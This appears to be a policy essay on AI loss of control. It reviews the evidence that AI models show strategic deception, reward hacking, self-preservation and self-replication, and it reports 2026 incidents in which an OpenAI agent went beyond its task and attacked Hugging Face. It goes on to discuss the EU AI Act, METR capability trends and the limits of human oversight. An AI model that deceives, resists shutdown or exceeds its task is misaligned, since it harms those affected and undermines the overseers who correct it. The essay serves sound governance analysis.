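| Strategic deception | Causing false beliefs in order to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing about itself and its circumstances, and using this | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Agency | Planning and acting on its own | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how people score its behaviour | 2 | Weakly plausible |
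| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that fits training but not later use | 1 | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to mean that some studies support the concern but have serious limitations. The term describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean "unlikely"; they give no probability. None of the 19 studies was rated "reasonable" for how well its results would carry over to real use.

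The only study that earned a strong verdict found that models lacked situational awareness. This seems to contradict the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that models regularly recognise tests. The two findings partly concern different abilities, since a model may recognise a familiar kind of test without knowing much about itself. The review also covers models only up to mid-2025, and more generous scoring could reverse its verdict on situational awareness. I would give more weight to the later finding, which also matters more for safety testing.

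The review has other weaknesses, most of which its authors acknowledge. They chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones. This should have made the evidence look stronger than it is, yet most of it still received only a "weakly". The three raters could also see comments from AI models, so their scores weren't entirely independent. The review also leaves out passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer step in effectively.

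Uuk and colleagues suspect that much better evidence may never exist for the most dangerous properties. No responsible researcher would let a model try to spread across the open internet as a test. A sceptic could fairly object that this excuses a lack of evidence indefinitely. But the 2026 incidents supply some of the missing evidence, because they involved real targets. They are evidence that agents will sometimes go well beyond their task, but much weaker evidence that agents seek power or resist being shut down.

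The review recommends steady investment in testing, and warns against both dismissing the risk of loss of control and raising a short-term alarm. It favours tests of what models do over questions about what they know of themselves, and also supports more realistic test environments, incident reporting and independent testers. It says regulators should give loss of control attention in proportion to the evidence, without neglecting better-documented risks, but should expect less evidence for it than for simpler risks because it is harder to study. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but they are in tension, and a regulator would still have to guess how many staff to assign to the risk.

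### Lost, at risk, or not guaranteed

People who debate these findings often conflate three claims: that humans have lost control of AI, that they may lose it, and that they can't take it for granted.

Whether people have already lost control depends partly on the definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares several definitions. RAND's covers situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The attack on Hugging Face arguably comes close to meeting it. The 2025 Singapore Consensus requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which rules the attack out.

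The Loss of Control Playbook (Stix et al.) grades cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to end. A "deviation" is minor and easy to end. "Bounded" loss of control does great harm, but people can still end it. "Strict" loss of control does great harm and is very hard to end. The known incidents of 2026 look like deviations. OpenAI lost control of some of its agents for a while, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that humanity has lost control of AI.

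The claim that people *may* lose control has enough support to be taken seriously, but far too little to estimate how likely it is. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe loss of control: AI systems must have the necessary abilities, tend to use them against human control, and operate in an environment that gives them the opportunity. They judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, and companies have given them more to do. Experts still disagree widely. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others find the whole scenario implausible.

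The evidence is strongest for the claim that nobody can take control of AI for granted. This holds even if AI systems don't scheme or want anything, because several premises of the argument for continued control lack secure support. Tests can miss dangers, monitors are losing some of their advantage, and it's uncertain whether either will keep up with more capable models. Sloppy security is one way people fail to control a machine, so even someone who blames every incident on it should accept the claim.

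A government can accept this conclusion without halting AI development or predicting disaster, but it has to budget for keeping control, including for drills and for staff who can take work back from AI.

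## The assumption that harms appear gradually

A government that can't be sure of controlling every AI system may still feel safe if it assumes that failures will start small and leave time for repairs. This gradual-harm assumption combines five claims, any one of which can be false while the others are true: that harms start small, that people can see them, that people can trace them to a cause, that people can undo them, and that they grow more slowly than institutions react.

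### Five claims in one

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society slowly. But several cases it discusses show that some of the five claims can be true when others are false.

In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the hour, and automated trading probably played a part. The harm was large from the start and happened too fast for any regulator to respond, but it was obvious and much of it was reversible. Regulators then introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

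The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Each mistake affected one patient, but these mistakes are hard to notice because doctors also sometimes miss sepsis without software.

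Critics blame many social ills on the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. If the critics are right, the harm built up over years in full view. But researchers still disagree about what the algorithms caused, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with transport, where it is usually fairly clear after an accident whether the product was at fault.

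Reversibility can also fail on its own. If a thief posts a secret AI model online, nobody can take back the copies, even if there is no damage for months and the police know exactly who did it.

Whether a harm grows too fast for an institution to respond depends on the institution as well as the harm. A hospital has plenty of time to respond to a fault that spreads over six months, but a parliament has very little. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this "pacing problem" exists even if AI adoption never speeds up.

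### Rules that need time

The EU AI Act relies on these claims in different places. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure.

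These deadlines are strict, but they apply only once somebody becomes aware of the incident, so a hidden fault like Epic's might never trigger them. A provider could also argue that there was no likely causal link, as social media companies might. The shorter limits suggest that legislators took fast harm seriously, but even a report made within two days mainly protects hospitals or power companies that have not yet been affected.

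The EU AI Act's risk tiers depend on new dangers starting small. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, and Article 7 lets the Commission add to them without a new law. The Commission must consider how much harm a use has already caused and how easily people can correct or reverse the results, so the legislators recognised that some harms are permanent. But it can add uses only within areas already on the list, such as employment and education, and adding a new area requires legislation. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list of uses every year, but to consider new areas only by August 2028 and every four years after that. The Commission may act sooner, but that timetable doesn't require it to.

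Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection to the tiers, that risks vary more within an area than between areas. An insurance company might use one AI system to decide claims and another only to turn scanned letters into text. They also expect AI to create tasks nobody has thought of yet, which regulators might misclassify if they set the categories in advance.

Article 113 of the EU AI Act staggers the dates on which its rules begin to apply, and legislators have since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 111 exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when those rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly. Companies need time to prepare, and it would be unfair to enforce rules before the technical standards exist, but a delay is safe only if little goes wrong in the meantime.

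Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programmes where companies can develop and test AI for a limited time before selling it. Authorities can suspend a test if they find a significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce. Sandboxes are a sensible way to find faults that show up in a small trial, but they won't reveal faults that appear only after thousands of organisations have installed the same system.

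Some governments outside the EU are more open about waiting for harm. Narayanan and Kapoor say the United States prefers to regulate only after known harms or market failures. The White House's 2026 recommendations to Congress fit that description, since they rely on existing regulators and reject a new one for AI. The British government's 2021 promise to assess long-term risks likewise depends on there being time to assess them.

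Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signals in the Noise* that risk-based regulation assumes harms can be foreseen. Another approach is to learn from experience after release, but they warn that a loss of control may not be reversible. Regulators might then be unable to use what they learn from the first case.

### Why harm might come slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that a new AI method does not affect society until companies build products with it and people change how they work. They distinguish the invention of new methods from innovation, which turns methods into products, and from the adoption and diffusion of those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a laboratory breakthrough can be sudden while its effects take decades.

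Electricity is the best example offered for this assumption. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. To gain more, they had to redesign the building around the production line, reorganise the work, and change how they hired and trained people, and they could only learn how by experimenting.

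Early figures on generative AI fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. But those figures are more than two years old and were collected before most companies had AI agents.

People also adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are most serious. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies had to try them on a few roads, learn from the results, and only then expand. If a product is dangerous, its maker ought to find out while few people use it. The self-driving company Cruise, which was more aggressive than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety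 record, lost its licence and fell behind.

This is good evidence that many harms start small and grow slowly, but much weaker evidence that people will notice them or trace them to a cause, as the Epic and social media cases show.

### Ways for harm to arrive at once

The argument also relies on risk coming mainly from deployment, so that harm appears slowly if deployment is slow. Several of the incidents of summer 2026 count against this view because they happened during testing. An AI system that can act on the internet can do harm before anyone adopts it, as OpenAI's agent did when it attacked Hugging Face.

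Attackers can also skip slow stages such as retraining staff and waiting for procurement approval. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor say their case for slow economic change doesn't apply to misuse. Whether misuse does more harm then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Defenders did well from earlier tools that find software flaws automatically, partly because they had better access to their own systems. But in an early period a 15-year-old could bring down some of the biggest shopping websites, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth either.

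Many copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each use different scheduling software, and each program has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. About ten hospitals will have a failure, probably on different days, and the rest can learn from them. If all 1,000 use the same model, with a 1% chance each year of a fault that affects every copy, the average is still ten failures a year. But most years will have none, and when the fault does occur, all 1,000 copies will fail at once, without the small first incident that the rules rely on.

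Narayanan and Kapoor take this danger seriously. They cite the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when one flaw exposed a huge number of machines, and they favour a wider variety of AI models partly for this reason. Slow adoption doesn't help once a model is in wide use, because a faulty update could reach every hospital in an afternoon even if the hospitals took ten years to install the model.

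AI abilities can also increase suddenly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person five hours, while Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, could do the same for tasks that take about 12 hours. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even so, a regulator who had approved a use based on the older model would have had little time to reconsider.

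The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the whole argument, including the claim that advanced AI will diffuse slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a narrower point that is harder to dismiss. It argues that effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't mean AI will resemble earlier technologies. Forty years of slow electrification are therefore much less useful as evidence about a technology that can carry out work by itself than as evidence about factories.

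### Deciding too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem for regulators that is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. For example, a health ministry could easily set conditions on AI scheduling before any hospital used it, but would have to guess which ones it needed. Ten years later it would know, but imposing them would mean rebuilding every hospital's timetable. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to correct later.

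Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma", in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to Government Transformation's summary, *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, governments that act too slowly may expose people to harm, while those that act without enough technical understanding may write rules that are badly designed or don't work. Collingridge was mainly concerned with how difficult change becomes, but the evidence dilemma would exist even if change stayed easy, because AI abilities may advance faster than anyone can study them.

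People disagree about how much evidence a government should need before it acts. Narayanan and Kapoor set a high bar for what they call extraordinary interventions, which restrict companies because of harms that have not yet happened. They point to the 1990s, when the US government limited exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory backdoors, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. The government later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, acting early would have done real damage.

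Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish "speculative" risks, where nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, from risks like nuclear war. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also class catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning an advanced AI system acting disastrously against its developers' or users' intentions, and recommend research to reduce the uncertainty. But the astronomers knew when the asteroid would arrive, and so how long they could keep measuring, whereas AI regulators have no such date. The AI Futures Project objects both to giving speculative risks a low priority and to delaying preparation for risks that aren't immediate.

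*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand very strong evidence before regulating. It also argues that the tobacco industry once used this demand to delay regulation, and it recommends that governments start with rules that produce evidence.

The two sides disagree less here than they seem to, because Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and monitor how people use AI. Jotwell, a journal in which law professors review each other's work, interprets their argument as a case against premature laws aimed at artificial general intelligence, but not against laws on harms that AI already causes. A government could therefore start collecting evidence without first deciding who is right about catastrophe.

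Collecting this evidence may be harder than either side suggests. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help competitors, which is a legitimate reason. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind them. Governments that have promised to follow the evidence therefore need the power to obtain it from companies.

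### A hundredfold between reviews

METR also publishes the best-known measure of AI progress, the "time horizon", which it describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR hires skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

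A time horizon of two hours means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled newcomer two hours. The model itself usually finishes sooner, since models tend to be several times faster than people.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a government reviews its AI rules every two years, then at that rate time horizons would double about 6.7 times between reviews, a roughly hundredfold increase. The best public models would go from about 27 hours now to about 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

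Growth in the time horizon depends heavily on its doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at about seven months for the longer period from 2019 to 2025. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow at each rate over several periods that matter to regulators.

| Period | Months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between yearly checks of the AI Act's list of high-risk uses | 12 | 10 times | 3 times |
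| Postponement of the first high-risk rules | 16 | 22 times | 5 times |
| Two-year review cycle | 24 | 100 times | 11 times |
| Between the AI Act's four-yearly reviews | 48 | 10,000 times | 116 times |

The figure of 10,000 is doubtful because a trend this fast may not last four years. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on LessWrong, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing budgets on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, so it shows no slowdown yet.

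The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. Even a 10% change would leave the two-year increase between 67-fold and 170-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3.

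It is much less clear what the increase means outside METR's tests. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. A model that can do tasks a hundred times as long isn't a hundred times as capable in any sense a regulator could use.

Real work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's data with what OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's measured horizon was growing much more slowly than the projections, and if that continues, the gap will widen. If both were doubling every 3.6 months, OpenAI's horizon would trail the projections by only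 about 18 months.

AI gains are largest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires more judgement, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is reassuring about some jobs but less so about hacking, because it is easy to check whether an agent has broken into a computer.

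None of these figures measures harm. A rough estimate of harm would multiply the number of tasks people give AI agents by the chance that a task goes wrong and the average damage when it does, then subtract the harm that defences prevent. Suppose companies give agents ten times as much work, and better training halves the failure rate. Harm still rises fivefold if the average damage and the defences stay the same. The time horizon isn't part of this calculation, although it probably affects every part of it.

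Steady growth in time horizons can also affect harm unevenly. Suppose an expert would need 40 hours to break into a certain kind of hospital network. A model with a time horizon of 10 hours would usually fail. After two doublings, which would take a little over seven months, new models would succeed about half the time. Successful attacks on these hospitals could go from very few to a great many, even though the time horizon had grown smoothly. If the hospitals used the same models to find and repair their weaknesses first, there might be no increase.

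To link capability to harm, a regulator would therefore need other data: how often agents cause damage per million tasks, how long people take to notice, and how long repairs take. These data would also show whether harm is growing faster than the regulator can react, which neither METR's trend nor a review date set years in advance can show. The trend does show that rules based on what models could do at one review may be badly out of date by the next.

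The trend can also change between reviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research.

### Slow harm that nobody can undo

Relying on the gradual-harm assumption is risky even without sudden disasters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society through small steps, without any AI system seizing power or even having that goal.

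"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work to function. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Even kings and dictators who treated people terribly needed soldiers, farmers and taxpayers, which somewhat limited how badly they could rule.

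AI could remove that limit. If it does most work better and more cheaply than people, wages fall and people can buy less. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. The companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for citizens to change course. Each of these steps might look reasonable to whoever takes it, because a company that keeps slow human decision-makers may lose business to one that doesn't.

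This loss of human influence would start small and take years, which is what people usually mean by gradual harm. But it would not fit the rest of the assumption, which is that people can see the harm, trace it to a cause and reverse it. People might not see their influence declining, since the economy could be booming and many of them could be getting richer. They would struggle to trace the decline to one cause, because no single company or system would be responsible. And they might be unable to reverse it, because they would already have lost the power that strikes, taxes and votes once gave them. A government that watched only for sudden disasters could miss a gradual harm that it might not be able to correct later.

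The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a catastrophe that begins slowly and ends suddenly. In her scenario, manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights each do limited damage, but together they weaken society until one more shock makes it collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control in much the same way. It concludes that governments would have to manage much of this risk after AI is in use, for instance by ensuring that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs. An incident report would be of little help, because the final shock might be an ordinary bank failure that a healthier society would have survived.

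*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the most detailed case against these scenarios, objecting that they treat technology as driving events and people as passive. Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include many feedback loops, but only ones that make matters worse, so their societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people who see their jobs and influence disappearing are likely to organise, strike and vote for someone who promises to stop it. They may do so well before AI can replace them, because people act on what they expect to happen, just as depositors who believe their bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

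This is a strong objection to the idea that disempowerment is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they argue that each attempt would meet pressure from elsewhere. For example, companies could use their wealth to weaken a law that protects jobs. That might happen, but it isn't obvious that the companies would always win.

Jedlička expects resistance to produce conflict, reversals and abrupt changes of direction, so his argument doesn't support the assumption that harms appear gradually. If he is right, people may well correct the course, but the process won't be slow or orderly, and regulators who planned for a steady trend would still be unprepared.

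Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will become unnecessary. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to supervising machines. They also think market forces will favour oversight, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect companies with strict human oversight to lose to those without it.

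Which of them is right probably depends on whether customers can see the mistakes and tell who made them. Passengers avoid an airline after a crash, so airlines have a good reason to keep people in charge. Social media companies had much less reason to change, because few users could tell what the algorithms had done to them. Competition is therefore more likely to preserve human control where harm is visible and traceable than in the slow, diffuse cases that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

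Governments could watch for such cases directly. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to estimate how far disempowerment has gone, and an obvious first measure is the share of national income that goes to workers. A fall well below its usual 60% would be a warning but not proof, since the share can fall for other reasons. A government could decide in advance how large a fall would make it act, preferably while it still depends on workers for most of its taxes.

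## Who is expected to keep watch over AI

Slow harm goes uncorrected if nobody is assigned to look for it. AI laws and strategies therefore rely on a third assumption, that an identifiable person or body will watch each AI system and be able to intervene.

National AI strategies name or imply at least six possible overseers. The operator is the person who works with a system, such as a radiologist who uses software to read scans. In this example, the deployer is the hospital that employs the radiologist, and the provider is the company that developed the software. An outside auditor may inspect the provider, a regulator may supervise everyone involved, and the state decides what powers the regulator has. An overseer is useful only if it knows what the system is doing, has the power to change it, can act in time, and has a reason to act. The table gives a rough assessment of each overseer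 against these four conditions.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Power | Time | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Knows the case, seldom the software | Can reject an output or stop the system | Often seconds per case | Wants to do well, but overruling the software takes effort |
| Deployer | Knows how it uses the system, not the system's flaws | Can stop using it | Hours or days | Bought it to save money |
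| Provider | Knows the system, not every use | Can change or withdraw it, except for downloaded copies | Hours, once somebody reports a fault | Fears lawsuits, but also lost sales |
| Outside auditor | Sees what the provider shows | Can usually only report | Visits now and then | Wants repeat business |
| Regulator | Relies on reports and inspections | Can impose fines and order recalls | Months | Has a public duty, but few staff |
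| State | Relies on its agencies | Can change the law | Months or years | Wants both safety and growth |

The six can make up for one another's weaknesses only if they share what they know. A provider may know that its software misreads scans from old machines but not which hospitals still have one, and a hospital with an old machine may never hear of the flaw. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that AI often separates knowledge from control in this way, whereas regulators assume that the firm they supervise has both. Trade secrecy makes the problem worse, and some risks appear only when several companies' products interact. Microsoft funded the research, but the conclusion that regulators should pay more attention to suppliers would apply to Microsoft too.

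Companies also have a reason not to monitor their AI too closely. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring creates evidence that a company knew about a problem. By finding bias in its software while satisfying one regulator, a bank may prove that it has broken the rules of two others. Regulators' oversight also has gaps. The British regulator Ofcom could investigate how the platform X handled the risk of users seeing illegal AI-generated images, but not how the standalone Grok service created them.

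### Article 14, step by step

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains an unusually detailed rule on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It first requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's official text, the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

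The provider then chooses safeguards to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. It builds some into the system "when technically feasible", for instance a warning when a scan looks unlike anything in the training data. It can leave others to the deployer, such as a rule that a second doctor reviews certain scans.

The deployer picks the people. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider must supply the system in such a way that these people can:

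- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

Deployers of face recognition and other remote identification systems also may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of these systems, if they consider the second check disproportionate.

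The list of abilities applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) concludes that some systems won't need every item, and that courts will have to work out what "effectively" means case by case. Legislators set no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. A bank could assign a well-trained employee to check 2,000 loan decisions a day, which would leave her about 14 seconds for each. A court might well rule that this isn't effective oversight, but only if somebody sued.

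Article 14 also requires only that overseers have the means to catch mistakes, not that anyone measure whether they do. Even if radiologists usually couldn't tell when the software was wrong, a provider could still supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and the hospital could still train its staff and give them authority. Both could then have good paperwork without patients being any safer. The article therefore depends on the assumption that people who have the right tools will generally use them well.

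Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto object to this premise in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), saying the AI Act credits overseers with "almost superhuman capacities". Some companies don't test the premise at all. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight.

Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica (2026), in *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight*, go further and call human oversight "an institutionalized fiction". They argue that people see only an interface, while the system itself works with numbers they cannot read. This conclusion seems too strong. A pilot also sees instruments instead of the air pressure on the wings, and can still land the plane. Oversight depends on whether the interface shows overseers what they need to know.

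### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but changed several rules around them and postponed both articles along with the other high-risk rules. Most older systems remain exempt even after the postponed rules take effect, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A welfare office could therefore use an older program to assess benefit claims for almost four more years without the kind of overseer Article 14 describes. Data protection law may still give claimants a right to human intervention if the decision is fully automated.

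Legislators also weakened the general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. Now they must "take measures to support" that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent, so the change matters most for other staff, including those who notice something odd and have to decide whether to report it.

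For AI inside regulated products, the Commission can now limit the application of Article 14 and other requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection. Most of the AI Act no longer applies to machinery, and the Commission has to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Neither change has to reduce safety, but the rules on who must be able to stop a factory robot will now belong in machinery law, which doesn't yet contain them.

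The amendments strengthen one watcher, the AI Office. It gets sole authority over many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, along with powers to inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties. If an AI company sells employers a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office supervises the company, while national authorities supervise the employers. A national authority that suspects the AI company of breaking the law can ask the office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. That wait is reasonable for a dispute over paperwork, but slow if the tool is rejecting qualified applicants every day.

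### How well people oversee machines

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Many restrict fully automated decisions or require that officials keep their discretion. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. He also warned that the promise of oversight can make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems.

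Experiments support the first conclusion. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. Both groups' gauges showed the same information.

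Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists often failed to correct wrong suggestions, although comparing good and bad advice doesn't show how they would have done alone.

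Overseers also seem to be poor at correcting bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI. People with no AI, or an unbiased one, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre reported that 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy were about as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one when making hiring and lending decisions.

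There is also evidence on the other side. For a time, a software fault gave workers at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania the wrong risk scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. The workers could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records, whereas the radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly read.

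People can also trust machines too little, so more scepticism doesn't always improve oversight. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that both laypeople and experts sometimes prefer a human prediction even after seeing that an algorithm is more accurate. Engineers have taken some tasks away from pilots because automation was safer. A good overseer has to know *when* to overrule the machine. Employers often buy a machine because it usually does the task better than she does, but that is also when this judgement is hardest.

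The evidence therefore shows that adding a person to a process does little by itself, though not that human oversight is useless. Lawmakers who assume otherwise may be relying on a safeguard that provides little protection.

### The moral crumple zone

If an overseer fails to catch a mistake, people may blame her for it even if she had little chance of catching it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

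In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although federal investigators criticised the company for doing too little about drivers who grow complacent when a car drives itself. The driver was partly to blame, but Uber had given her the job of monitoring an automated system, which people are known to do badly.

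An organisation can also claim that nobody is to blame. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence and held that whoever deploys such a system is responsible for using its output, but its decision came after families had suffered for years. A liability rule can encourage an organisation to appoint someone to watch its AI system, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will be appointed.

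British financial regulation offers a way to keep blame from falling on the most junior person. Senior managers at banks are personally responsible for meeting certain standards and, unlike a clerk, they can hire more staff or cancel a project. But according to a 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority, AI agents could leave the regulator unable to identify a responsible person.

### Conditions for oversight that works

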